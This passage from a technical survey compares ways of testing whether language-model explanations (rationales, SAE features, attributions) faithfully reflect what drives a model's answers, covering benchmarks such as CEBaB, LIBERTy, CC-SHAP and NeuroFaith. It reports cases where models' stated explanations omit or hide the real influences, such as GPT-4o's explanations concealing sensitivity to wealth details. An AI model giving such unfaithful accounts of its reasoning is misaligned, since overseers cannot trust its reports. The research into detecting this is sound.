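Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise the simulator's accuracy by 0.05 on average, while the other 10 lower it by 0.10. The ordinary average gain is 0.035, but the leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is −0.025 because it weights the two groups equally. Leaking does not make an explanation bad, and by this test about 85% of human explanations leaked in one dataset and 97% in another. When nearly all explanations leak, half of the score depends on the few that don't, and *RORA* (2024) notes that the score is undefined when all of them leak.

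The formula doesn't fit ConSim directly, because its test texts don't have individual explanations to sort. A tester could instead give the simulator only the overview of concepts and ask it to match the anonymous classes to their real names. The better the simulator does at this, the less a tester can learn about the classifier from a high ConSim score.

Another solution is to compare each explanation with one that adds nothing beyond the input and the label. *REV* (2022) uses a "vacuous" rationale that only combines the two in a sentence, such as a statement that the premise implies the hypothesis. The classes-as-concepts baseline does much the same for internal features. A feature explanation would have to beat this baseline to show that it contains more than the label. In the 2026 study, no method did so when the class names were hidden. When the names were visible, SAE features beat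 the baseline by at most about 0.02.

### Who wrote the rationales

In the 2026 study, Poché and colleagues used rationales written by Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model, rather than by the classifiers being explained. The classifiers for BIOS and GoEmotions could not have written rationales because they are versions of RoBERTa, a model that reads a text and outputs a label. An appendix compares Qwen's rationales with those of another small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and their scores differ by only 0.0017.

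The study therefore grades rationales written by Qwen, not by the classifier being explained. If the classifier labels a biography "dentist" because of an Indian surname, Qwen can find a plausible reason for the label in the text without knowing that the surname mattered. The rationale would not show the simulator that the classifier relies on surnames. The SAE features, by contrast, came from the classifier's activations, and the LIME attributions came from experiments on it.

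The lack of a clear gain from rationales is therefore not evidence that models explain themselves badly. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other models were nearly as useful as a model's own, but those came from much stronger models explaining their own answers. Here Qwen3.5-2B, a model with two billion parameters, explained the labels of a different kind of system. It also belongs to the same family as one of the simulators. Poché and colleagues concede that this isn't entirely fair, though the two rationale writers' scores were too close for it to matter much.

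### Recommendations and limits

Poché and colleagues recommend choosing more texts that the classifier labelled wrongly. If the classifier had mislabelled 80% of the test texts, a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 0.2, leaving more room for explanations to improve the score. This would help with datasets like IMDB, but less where simulators make many of the same errors as the classifier anyway.

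They also advise testers to include a baseline that only leaks the label and to use several simulators, preferring the more capable ones. Testers should repeat the test with enough random sets of texts and report the size of each difference as well as its significance. The tasks should be new or difficult, so that a simulator can't solve them from memory.

Their own experiments don't meet all of these conditions. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and had almost certainly encountered similar tasks in training. The results might not hold for larger models. A better simulator might infer that Indian names push the classifier towards "dentist" and use this to predict the classifier's errors. It might also label the texts more accurately, which would bring its score closer to 0.5 and make it look worse.

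The results also don't show which explanations would help people. The original *ConSim* paper cites research in which language models and human participants led to similar conclusions, but notes that nobody has proved that people would produce the same ranking of methods.

### A fair three-way test

A fair comparison needs a model that can provide all three types of explanation. A language model with open weights could answer a question and write a rationale, and the tester could extract features and attributions from the same answer. The classifiers in the 2026 study can't provide all three, and their single-label decisions are much simpler than most uses of language models.

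Several other conditions should be the same for all three:

| Condition | In the 2026 study | In a fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rationale | A separate language model | The explained model |
| Scope | Class overviews for concepts, single examples for the others | The same scope for all |
| Explained decisions | The same 20 examples | The same examples |
| Length and wording | Lists, scores and sentences | The same length limit, with several wordings of each |
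| Empty explanation | Class names presented as concepts | The same label-only text for all |
| Simulator and test texts | The same for all | The same for all, with unfamiliar tasks |

Asking for a rationale can change the answer, as Huang and colleagues found with ChatGPT. The tester should therefore collect all three explanations from one run, so that they explain the same answer. A chain of thought makes this harder because it becomes part of the input before the model answers. An attribution method could then assign importance to words in the chain as well as in the question, and the tester would have to decide whether to count both.

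Equal wording is also difficult to achieve. Rewriting attributions removed most of their benefit in Hong and Roth's study, so forcing all explanations into one style could penalise one type more than another. For internal features, the choice of label can also affect the score. In the 2026 study, word lists scored significantly higher than labels written by a language model for five of the six types of concept prompt. A low score might therefore be due to the label rather than the feature, and testing each feature with both kinds of label would help to show which.

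Finally, each type of explanation needs a control from another model that gave the same answers. The tester would replace the rationale, the features or the attributions with the other model's. Suppose a model's own rationales raise the simulator's accuracy by 10 points and the other model's raise it by 8, while its own features raise it by 6 and the other model's by 1. The rationales would be more useful to the simulator, but the features would provide more information specific to the tested model, since their advantage over the other model's is 5 points, compared with 2 for the rationales.

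## Measured concept effects as a common reference

In a simulation test, the score depends partly on the simulator's prior knowledge. A test based on measured concept effects needs no simulator. The tester lists the concepts in the input, such as service speed and food quality, and turns each explanation into claims about how much each concept mattered. The tester then changes one concept at a time in the text, runs the model again to measure the effect, and compares the measured effects with the claims. These effects don't depend on the explanation, so they can serve as a common reference for rationales, input attributions and lists of features.

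### Effects and errors

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, introduced the two formulas that this approach uses. Let f(x) be the model's output for the text x, and let x′ be the same text after a concept has changed from the value c to c′. The concept effect is

effect(x, c → c′) = f(x′) − f(x)

An explanation E predicts this effect. Its error is the average distance between prediction and measurement:

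error(E) = average over pairs (x, x′) of dist( f(x′) − f(x), E(x, c → c′) )

A tester could change "slow service" to "fast service" in the restaurant review by writing "We waited five minutes and nobody apologised, though the soup was good". If the probability of "negative" then falls from 0.95 to 0.20, the effect is 0.20 − 0.95 = −0.75.

Suppose also that ablating the feature "complaint about delay" lowered the probability by 0.55. If the tester takes −0.55 as the feature explanation's prediction, its error is 0.20. The rationale "The service was slow" implies a fall but not its size, so the tester has to supply a number. Supplying −0.70 gives the rationale an error of 0.05, which is lower than the feature explanation's, while supplying −0.40 gives it an error of 0.35, which is higher.

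### Edited restaurant reviews

Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable and paid people to rewrite them with the aim of making one aspect (food, service, ambience or noise) positive, negative or unmentioned and keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals, and five people gave each one an overall rating of one to five stars. Five people also checked the aspects, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had the intended value.

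The reference is the effect on the model, which can differ from the effect on people. Changing the service from negative to positive raised the rating predicted by BERT, a language model trained here to rate reviews, by 1.42 stars on average, but raised people's ratings by only 0.98. An explanation that correctly described what diners care about would therefore have understated how much service affected BERT's ratings.

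Abraham and colleagues tested six explanation methods and a simple matching baseline. To predict the effect of an edit, the baseline looks for another original review that has the same aspect values as the edited one and uses the model's output for that review. These are the errors for BERT, where lower is better:

| Method | How it predicts the effect | Total error | Direction error | Size error |
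|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two random sets of probabilities | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Matching | A similar original review | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | Average outputs for reviews with each value | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | A small model that predicts the output from the aspects | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | Sensitivity to a concept direction in the activations | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
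| ConceptSHAP | Credit shared among such directions | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| INLP | Removal of the concept from the activations | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CausaLM | A copy of the model trained to ignore the concept | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The total error is the Euclidean distance between the predicted and measured changes in the probabilities of the five ratings. The direction error (cosine distance) measures only how the directions of these changes differ, and the size error measures only how their sizes differ. Matching had the lowest size error, S-Learner had the lowest total error, and INLP had the lowest direction error by a small margin. Most of the other methods did not beat matching on any of the three.

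TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP read the model's activations, so they are the closest to internal-feature explanations. Their scores depend partly on how Abraham and colleagues converted their output. TCAV normally reports the share of texts for which moving along the concept direction raises a label's score. To get an effect for a single review, Abraham and colleagues instead rescaled the score's sensitivity to that movement. The adapted method doesn't distinguish between an edit that makes the service good and one that removes any mention of it, so it predicts the same effect for both. INLP has a similar limitation but still predicted the direction of effects well for BERT. For GPT-2, its direction error was 1.00, the same as for random predictions.

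The total error can also favour an explanation that predicts no effect. On an LSTM, an older type of network, CausaLM had a direction error of 1.00 and total and size errors of 0.76. Predicting zero for every edit would produce this pattern, because the total and size errors would then both equal the size of the measured effect. Matching had a higher total error, 0.86, although its predictions contained far more information about direction.

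Even a perfect explanation would have some error, because the edits vary. In 176 cases, the dataset contains two edits of the same review with the same goal. In most of these pairs, the two edits' overall ratings differed by no more than one star, but a prediction that fits one edit exactly may be wrong for the other.

### Texts generated from a causal model

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that human edits only approximate what the text would have been if the concept had been different. They therefore start from a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each concept's value from the concepts that influence it and a random noise term. GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a persona (with details such as the writer's hobbies) and a template for the structure.

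Each counterfactual keeps the same noise, persona and template but changes one concept. Every concept that depends on it is recalculated, and GPT-4o writes the text again with random sampling turned off, so that chance differences in wording don't add to the effect.

One dataset consists of interviews with nurses. The equation for a nurse's department is

department = 0.5 · gender + 0.4 · race + 0.4 + noise

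rounded to a whole number from 0 to 3. For a man (coded 1) who is African American (coded 0), noise of 0.7 gives 1.6, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. If the nurse is a woman (coded 0), the same noise gives 1.1, which rounds to 1, intensive care. Toker and colleagues print a pair of interviews in which changing the gender from male to female changed the department in this way.

In the nurse dataset, the explained model predicts whether the nurse will experience violence at work. In another, it predicts a disease from a medical forum post, and in the third, it predicts a job applicant's quality from a personal statement. The texts average more than 300 words, and each dataset has at least eight concepts and between 932 and 1,317 pairs of original and counterfactual texts.

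Toker and colleagues average the three distances from *CEBaB* into one error distance. They also introduce order-faithfulness, which asks whether the explanation correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text:

order-faithfulness = share of labels j for which sign(Δ₁ⱼ − Δ₂ⱼ) = sign(E₁ⱼ − E₂ⱼ)

Here Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the measured effects of the two changes, and E₁ and E₂ are the predicted ones. The score is averaged over texts and pairs of changes. An explanation can use any scale, because only the order counts. Guessing the signs at random would give about 0.5.

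They explained five models, from DeBERTa to GPT-4o, with eight methods from four families. Seven of the methods explain single predictions:

| Family | Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Similar embeddings from a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching | Similar predicted probabilities of the concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching | Same predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
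| Matching | Similar general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching | Similar embeddings from a model not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure | LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method uses a DeBERTa model trained on the same prediction task. Its error distance was 0.16 when explaining DeBERTa and 0.48 when explaining GPT-4o, so it may do well partly because it is similar to one of the explained models. LEACE removes a concept from the activations, and Toker and colleagues tested it only on the disease dataset and on models whose activations they could edit. On that dataset, its error was close to that of Gemini's edits (0.65 and 0.67). The fourth family, concept attribution, consists of ConceptSHAP combined with TCAV, which the researchers used only to rank concepts over a whole dataset.

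Neither *CEBaB* nor *LIBERTy* ranks stated rationales or SAE features. Toker and colleagues explicitly exclude free-text explanations. The methods that use activations start from examples labelled for a concept and look for its direction, so researchers don't have to match directions to concepts afterwards, as they do with SAE features.

Gemini's edits scored surprisingly low, given that Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that edits by a language model gave the best explanations on *CEBaB*. Toker and colleagues argue that language models edit text much as people do, so a benchmark based on human edits favours them. Gemini's edits may also have scored low because it lacked the equations, which were needed to work out that this particular nurse would have worked in intensive care as a woman.

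The disagreement is about which effect an explanation should describe. Suppose a model ignores gender and predicts violence only from the department. The rationale "Psychiatric departments are dangerous" would be right. LIBERTy would still measure an effect of gender, because changing the gender changed the department. This measured effect correctly describes how the prediction would differ if the nurse were a woman, but it is a poor guide to which part of the interview the model used. Human edits that hold the other aspects constant fit the second question better, as do most explanations of a single decision.

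### Effects compared with mentions

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, do apply measured effects to stated rationales. They compare the concepts that change a model's answers with the concepts that its explanations cite, using three quantities:

- CE, the causal concept effect, is the KL divergence between the model's answers to the edited and the original question, averaged over the edits of that concept.
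- EE, the explanation-implied effect, is the share of explanations that imply that the concept influenced the answer. It covers the explanations of both the original and the edited questions.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in a question.

Unlike the concept effect in *CEBaB*, CE has no sign and can take different values for equal changes in probability. If an edit lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.95 to 0.20, CE is 1.91. If it lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.10, CE is 1.40. The earlier formula gives an effect of −0.75 in both cases.

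Matton and colleagues used 30 questions from each of two datasets. BBQ tests for social bias with deliberately ambiguous questions about two people, and MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams. GPT-4o listed the concepts, edited the questions and judged which concepts each explanation claimed as influences. Each model answered every version of a question 50 times. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals:

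| Model | Faithfulness on BBQ | Faithfulness on MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The oldest model had the highest score on both datasets, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain.

One BBQ question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with the measurements and the other checks the oven. The models have to say who is "generally incompetent", or that the answer is undetermined:

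| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE | Claude: CE | Claude: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | | −0.34 | | 0.45 | |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. When the editor removed the details about the men's wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that safety training made the model avoid a choice when social identity was involved, and that its explanations hid this. The measurements show that the wealth details affected the model's answers, but they don't show that safety training was the reason.

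A correlation over so few concepts per question is unreliable, so Matton and colleagues estimate all the questions together in a Bayesian model that pulls each score towards the dataset average. For GPT-4o, the plain correlation of the three pairs is about −0.50, while the reported score is −0.34. For Claude, all three effects round to 0.03, so its explanations have hardly any variation to match. Its score of 0.45 has an interval from −0.18 to 1.00.

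A model can also get a positive score on BBQ with little information about its own decisions. Both GPT models' explanations nearly always cited what the people were doing and left out their identities, whatever the measured effects. They also left out incidental details such as the time and place, which had little effect on the answers. An explanation that cited the usual reasons would correctly omit these details without any information about the model. Repeating the test with borrowed explanations, as in the control by Mayne and colleagues, could show how much of the correlation comes from such guesses.

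The MedQA results include clearer failures. In one question, a confused man with a very low body temperature arrives from an apartment that was "pretty cold", and the model has to name the drug responsible. Removing the remark about the apartment had by far the largest effect on Claude's answers (CE = 1.32), but only 16% of its explanations cited it. Every explanation cited the physical examination, which had a CE of 0.05.

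### Converting explanations into concept scores

Matton and colleagues avoid assigning a size to each mention by using a correlation, which ignores scale. This helps rationales but discards information from feature explanations. An invented example for the restaurant review shows both effects. The rationale names only the service, so the speed of service gets a 1. The feature "complaint about delay" counts towards the same concept with its ablation effect of 0.55, while "contrast", with an effect of 0.20, matches nothing on the list. The tester can leave it out or assign it to the food, since it concerns the praise for the soup:

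| Concept | Size of measured effect | Rationale | Features without "contrast" | Features with "contrast" as food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of service | 0.75 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Politeness of staff | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Food | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with measured effects | | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Average error | | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

The rationale scores either the same as the features or better on correlation. The features have a lower average error than the rationale if the tester leaves "contrast" out, and a higher one if the tester assigns it to the food. None of these differences comes from the model or from the content of either explanation.

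Sampling 50 explanations turns a yes-or-no mention into a rate, but the rate measures how often the model cites a concept, not how important it says the concept is. A concept that the model calls minor in every explanation could get an EE of 1. The rate also omits the direction of the claimed influence, which is also lost when a tester turns a rationale into a list of words to delete. Matton and colleagues' prompt instructs GPT-4o to separate concepts merely mentioned in an explanation from those presented as influences. A tester could also ask the model for signed numbers, but in Huang and colleagues' study, asking for word scores changed the labels the model gave. Order-faithfulness requires a ranking rather than numbers, but a rationale that names two concepts may not show which mattered more.

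**Features without a concept.** Leaving out features that match no concept makes the explanation look simpler than it is, and assigning them to the nearest concept can add errors. A tester could report the share of the total feature effect that matched no concept, or add "contrast" to the list and edit the review to remove it. With the second option, each explanation partly determines which concepts it is tested on. A list that a language model writes from the question alone favors rationales instead, because it probably contains the kinds of concepts they mention.

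Ablating a feature also differs slightly from editing the review to change the service. Setting "complaint about delay" to zero removes the complaint, whereas the edited review may activate another feature, such as one for praise of quick service. The explanation would not list that feature because it was inactive in the original review. The prediction of −0.55 could then fall short of the measured −0.75 even if the features were accurate. Edits that remove any mention of the concept are a fairer reference for ablation. For this reason, Toker and colleagues used LEACE only where the absence of a concept has a clear meaning, as with a symptom.

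**Correlated concepts.** GPT-4o sometimes listed the same information as two concepts. For a man with a suspected heart attack, it listed his symptoms and his reason for coming to hospital, which were both the same chest pain, sweating and nausea. If the editor removes one and leaves the other in the text, the answer may not change. A rationale that cites the chest pain then looks unfaithful even if the model relied on that symptom. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together in future work. This would detect the joint effect, but the tester would still have to decide how much of it to attribute to each concept. An internal feature for pain could likewise belong to either concept.

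**Faulty edits.** Realistic edits avoid the fragments left by deleting single words, but they can change too much or too little. Matton and colleagues checked 100 counterfactuals and found errors in 6% of the BBQ sample and 10% of the MedQA sample. In one faulty edit, GPT-4o removed the word "man" but kept "he", so the patient's gender was still clear. Incomplete edits like this make the concept look less important. In another, GPT-4o was supposed to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman but also swapped their sexes, so any effect of sex would count as an effect of race. A third edit removed an ultrasound finding from a question that still asked about "this adnexal mass".

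The edited restaurant review has a milder form of the problem. Few people would expect an apology for a five-minute wait, so "nobody apologised" now sounds odd. Removing the clause would make the review more natural, but the edit would then change how polite the staff were as well as how fast the service was. Changing a concept inside the activations avoids rewriting the text, but it is a different test with its own side effects.

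LIBERTy reduces such problems by generating both texts from recorded values, but the texts don't always express those values. People who checked a sample found 94% of the concept values in the texts on average, but only 85% in the personal statements. If a text fails to express the new value, the measured effect is too small, and an explanation that correctly named the concept gets a worse score. This error would affect both a feature explanation and a rationale if both named the concept, and would also distort the comparison between them if only one did.

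## Grading a rationale by its agreement with internal evidence

Editing the text provides a reference that is independent of both explanations. Some researchers instead gather evidence about how the model processed the text and grade the stated rationale by how well it agrees with that evidence. This produces a single score that involves both explanations, so readers can easily mistake it for a comparison between them.

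### Shared metrics and agreement tests

With a shared metric, the tester scores both explanations against the model, and each gets its own score. In an agreement test, one explanation serves as the standard for the other, and there is only one score. These invented scores for the restaurant review show what the second design leaves out:

| Case | Rationale against the model | Features against the model | Agreement between the two |
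|---|---|---|---|
| Both are accurate | 0.9 | 0.9 | High |
| Only the rationale is accurate | 0.9 | 0.2 | Low |
| Only the features are accurate | 0.2 | 0.9 | Low |
| Both make the same mistake | 0.2 | 0.2 | High |

Low agreement doesn't show which explanation is better. Two explanations can also agree closely and both be wrong, which is a realistic possibility because language models usually write both the rationale and the feature labels. Suppose the classifier reacts to the word *nobody*, which occurs mostly in complaints about waiting. A labelling model could easily call the feature "complaint about delay", and the classifier's rationale could just as easily cite slow service.

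An agreement test can still expose an unfaithful rationale if its standard is reliable, so how much we can learn from the test depends on where the standard comes from.

### Input contributions to the answer and the explanation

Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, use input attributions as the standard. Their measure, CC-SHAP, compares what each input token contributes to the answer with what it contributes to the explanation:

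1. Mask various subsets of the input and record how much each token raises or lowers the probability of the answer. The weighted average of these changes is the token's Shapley value, φⱼ.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, rⱼ = φⱼ / Σ|φᵢ|, so that the results no longer depend on how probable the answer was.
3. Do the same for every token of the explanation and average the results for each input token.
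4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the answer and the explanation use the input in the same proportions, and −1 if the proportions are exactly opposite.

Suppose the words *waited*, *hour*, *soup* and *nobody* contribute 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 to the label "negative", and 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0.2 to the rationale "The service was slow". CC-SHAP is 0.92, even though the rationale leaves out the praise for the soup.

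The measure doesn't use the meaning of the rationale, a limitation it shares with Ambsdorf's deletion test. Parcalabescu and Frank report that scores hardly varied when they repeated the test, because the input contributions stayed almost the same even when the model wrote a different explanation. They count this stability as an advantage, but it also suggests that rationales with different content can get nearly the same score.

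On e-SNLI, the average scores of 11 open models ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 across both post-hoc explanations and chains of thought. In the LLaMA 2 and Mistral families, models trained for chat usually scored higher than their base versions. On another task, spotting statements that contradict common sense, the highest score for chains of thought was 0.35, from GPT-2, the weakest model, whose answers were no better than chance. Some of the low scores could reflect rough estimates, since the number of masked copies is only one more than twice the number of tokens. For a text of 20 tokens, that is 41 of about a million possible subsets.

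### The self-consistency argument

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP, like the existing tests of rationales, measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. A typical test changes the input and checks whether the model's outputs are still consistent with each other. In the counterfactual edits test, for example, a helper model inserts words that change the prediction, and the new explanation fails if it doesn't mention them. Such tests compare the model's outputs with each other without examining the process that produced them.

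According to the argument, self-consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. Training could make a model's answers and explanations match even if separate processes produced them, perhaps without any shared parameters. A model could also contradict itself while using the same parameters for both.

The first half of this argument is convincing. The simulation tests support it, since explanations borrowed from a different model fitted the explained model's answers nearly as well. The claim that self-consistency is necessary is less certain for any particular test. Inserted words may change the prediction by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text. An explanation that cites that part could be accurate and still fail the counterfactual edits test.

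Parcalabescu and Frank also ran the existing tests on the same models and data, which earlier researchers had not done. These are the shares of chains of thought that passed on e-SNLI:

| Test | A chain passes if | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 2 7B chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biasing features | A suggested answer doesn't change the model's answer, or the chain mentions it | 1% | 38% | 100% |
| Filler tokens | Replacing the chain with ellipses changes the answer | 57% | 27% | 0% |
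| Adding mistakes | A mistake in the chain changes the answer | 58% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording the start of the chain leaves the answer unchanged | 47% | 71% | 100% |

GPT-2's answers rarely change after an edit, so it passes every test that rewards an unchanged answer and fails the rest, which reward a changed one. Its scores therefore don't show whether its chains describe its reasoning. The LLaMA results show that the tests measure different things, but one of them could still measure faithfulness. The comparison can't determine whether one does without knowing which chains are faithful.

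They argue that judging faithfulness requires looking inside the model, and that even then nobody knows how much the parameters that produce the answer can differ from those that produce the explanation before the explanation counts as unfaithful. They suggest that future work use mechanistic interpretability.

### Looking for a rationale's concepts inside the model

Bhan and colleagues offer *NeuroFaith* as a way to meet this objection. A second language model first extracts the concepts that the rationale presents as important. An "interpreter", which is a method for reading or editing activations, then tests each concept at selected layers and token positions. Faithfulness is the share of the p named concepts that pass:

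F = (1/p) · (number of named concepts with an internal score above 0)

The framework has two versions, which provide different kinds of evidence. Bhan and colleagues put "mechanistic faithfulness" in the title when they revised the paper for ICML 2026. They describe the method as testing whether concepts influence the prediction, but only the second version of the framework tests this directly.

**Finding a concept.** The first version uses questions that require two steps, such as naming the country of origin of the person who directed the film *Persona*. The intermediate answer, Ingmar Bergman, is called the bridge object. The interpreter, Patchscopes, inserts an activation from the original run into a new prompt that has the model describe the activation in words. Bhan and colleagues take two readings from each of seven fairly early layers and count the rationale as faithful if the bridge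 object it names appears in any reading.

In one example, the model correctly named William Chomsky as the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, but its rationale named Morris Halle as the spouse. The internal readings contained Noam Chomsky, so the rationale failed. It would have passed a counterfactual edits test, because the inserted word was "spouse" and the rationale mentioned a spouse.

These are the results for questions that the models answered correctly:

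| Model | Rationale names the right bridge object | Readings contain the right one | Readings contain the one in the rationale (faithful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

The third and fourth columns differ because a rationale can faithfully describe mistaken reasoning. In 6.4% of the cases for Gemma-2-27B, the rationale named the wrong bridge object and the same wrong name appeared in the readings. A comparison with the correct reasoning would have penalised these rationales, although they may describe what the model did.

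Finding a name in the activations doesn't show that the model used it. The model could have represented Bergman and still answered "Sweden" from a direct association between the film and the country.

**Erasing a concept.** The second version intervenes on the model's activations. Bhan and colleagues apply it to news articles and legal clauses, using lists of concepts with labelled examples. They represent a concept by the average activation of texts that contain it minus the average of texts that don't. They then subtract this vector from the activation at the final token, in steps from none of it to all of it, and fit a straight line to the label's probability across those steps. The concept's internal score is the slope of the line, or 0 if the slope is not statistically significant.

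As printed, the formula has the wrong sign. Erasing a concept that supports the label lowers the label's probability, which gives a negative slope, but F counts scores above 0. The actual calculations presumably reversed the sign or used the size of the slope.

Average faithfulness for correctly classified news articles was 54.6% for Gemma-2-2B, 96.0% for Gemma-2-9B and 74.0% for Gemma-2-27B. For legal clauses, it was between 53% and 59% for the three Gemma models and 94.8% for Mistral-7B. These percentages look precise, but several features of the method make them hard to interpret:

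- F measures precision and ignores omissions. A rationale that names one influential concept and leaves out four others gets a perfect score. Claude's explanations that left out the patient's cold apartment show how much an omission can matter.
- The second language model checks only concepts that occur in the input. If a rationale cites something the article never mentions, F doesn't fall.
- A tiny effect counts as much as a large one if it is steady enough to be significant.
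- Some concepts are close to the label itself. The list for news includes "sports events", "athletic competitions" and "jargon specific to the sport". For Gemma-2-27B, a simple classifier detected all three best at layer 45, near the end of the network, with almost identical accuracy. Erasing any of them may amount to erasing "sport", so nearly any rationale about sport would pass.

Even so, the erasure version goes further than the tests that Parcalabescu and Frank criticised. Those tests usually make the model produce a new answer, and often a new explanation, and then compare outputs. Erasure keeps the original rationale and checks its claim about the original text by changing one internal quantity. The tester still judges by the model's output, but the output now responds to a change in the process that the rationale is supposed to describe.

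This answers the objection as far as the rationale's content is concerned, but it doesn't show that the model wrote the rationale because the concept had influenced the answer. A rationale that is accurate by luck may still count as faithful, but the reason the model wrote it matters when deciding whether to trust its next, untested rationale.

### Shared features that cause the answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use SAE features to separate agreement from causation. They compare a run in which the model answers directly with one in which it answers after a chain of thought:

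1. Record the activation at the position of the answer in each run.
2. Pass both activations through the same SAE and list the active features.
3. Measure how much the lists overlap. One measure is the number of shared features divided by the number that are active in at least one run.
4. Subtract the shared features from the activation in the direct run and measure the fall in the probability of the answer, Δp.

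Suppose the direct run on the restaurant review activates "complaint about delay", "contrast" and "restaurant review", and the run with a chain of thought activates "complaint about delay", "restaurant review" and "poor service". The overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. If subtracting the two shared features only lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.85 (Δp = 0.05), those features hardly affect the answer.

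Wang and colleagues tested five models on four datasets. The results for LogiQA, a set of logic questions, show why overlap is a poor guide to influence. The last column gives the fall after subtracting random features that were active only in the direct run:

| Model | Features active in the direct run | Share also active after the chain | Δp, shared features | Δp, random other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
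| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 75% | 0.145 | 0.068 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 55% | 0.512 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 61% | 0.642 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 68.2 | 62% | 0.197 | 0.034 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.1 | 64% | 0.356 | 0.035 |

Llama had the largest overlap and the smallest effect. The link between overlap and effect was also weak within models. Examples with above-median similarity between the two lists were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median Δp. A test of overlap alone would therefore have missed most of what Δp measures.

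Differences between models are less informative because each model family has its own SAEs. Subtracting the shared features removes about 13 features from Llama and 61 from Qwen3-8B.

The random control on LogiQA also often has too few features to remove. For Llama, a typical question has only about 4 features that are active in the direct run alone, so the control can't remove 13. The other four models have the same shortage. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, four of the five models have enough features for an equal control, and the gap between the effects of shared and random features is smaller. For Qwen3-8B, removing shared features lowered the probability by 0.169, and removing random ones lowered it by 0.096.

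Keeping only the shared features is a useful second check. Across the models and the three multiple-choice datasets, this restored the original probability almost exactly on average, while an equal number of random features restored 45% of it. For Llama on LogiQA, however, random features restored 92%. Llama's effect there also came mostly from features shared on more than 90% of the questions, since only 30% of it remained when Wang and colleagues left those features in place. Like a feature that is active in every review, these features provide little information about any particular answer.

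Wang and colleagues include only questions on which the two runs give the same answer. Both activations therefore come from a model that is about to write, say, "B", and features that promote "B" would be shared and influential whatever the chain contained. In their printed example, the answer appears in the chain before the model gives it. They tried to rule out this explanation by exempting features that are active when the model reads the letter on its own. Exempting them hardly changed Δp, but a feature that makes the model write a letter need not be active when the model reads one. The largest effects mostly occurred in the later layers, where information about the coming answer is likely to be strongest.

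A chain of thought is supposed to explain the answer that follows it, but here it is graded against the features behind a separate run, in which the model answered without a chain. A model that needs the chain to solve a maths problem may reach the answer by a different route from the one it took in the direct run. The chain could describe that route correctly and still overlap little with the direct run's features. Average Δp on GSM8K was between 0.04 and 0.17, the lowest of the four datasets for every model. That could mean that the chains were unfaithful, that the models relied on them to reach the answer, or that the answer's probability started low and couldn't fall far.

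The score also doesn't use the wording of the chain. In a separate case study, Wang and colleagues compared descriptions of the shared features with the chain's text and found that the text didn't always reflect influential features. For a question about Chinese folk art, one shared feature responded to exam-style text and Chinese-to-English translations. The chain, as printed, discussed the crisis in folk art and rejected other answer options, but didn't mention exams or translation.

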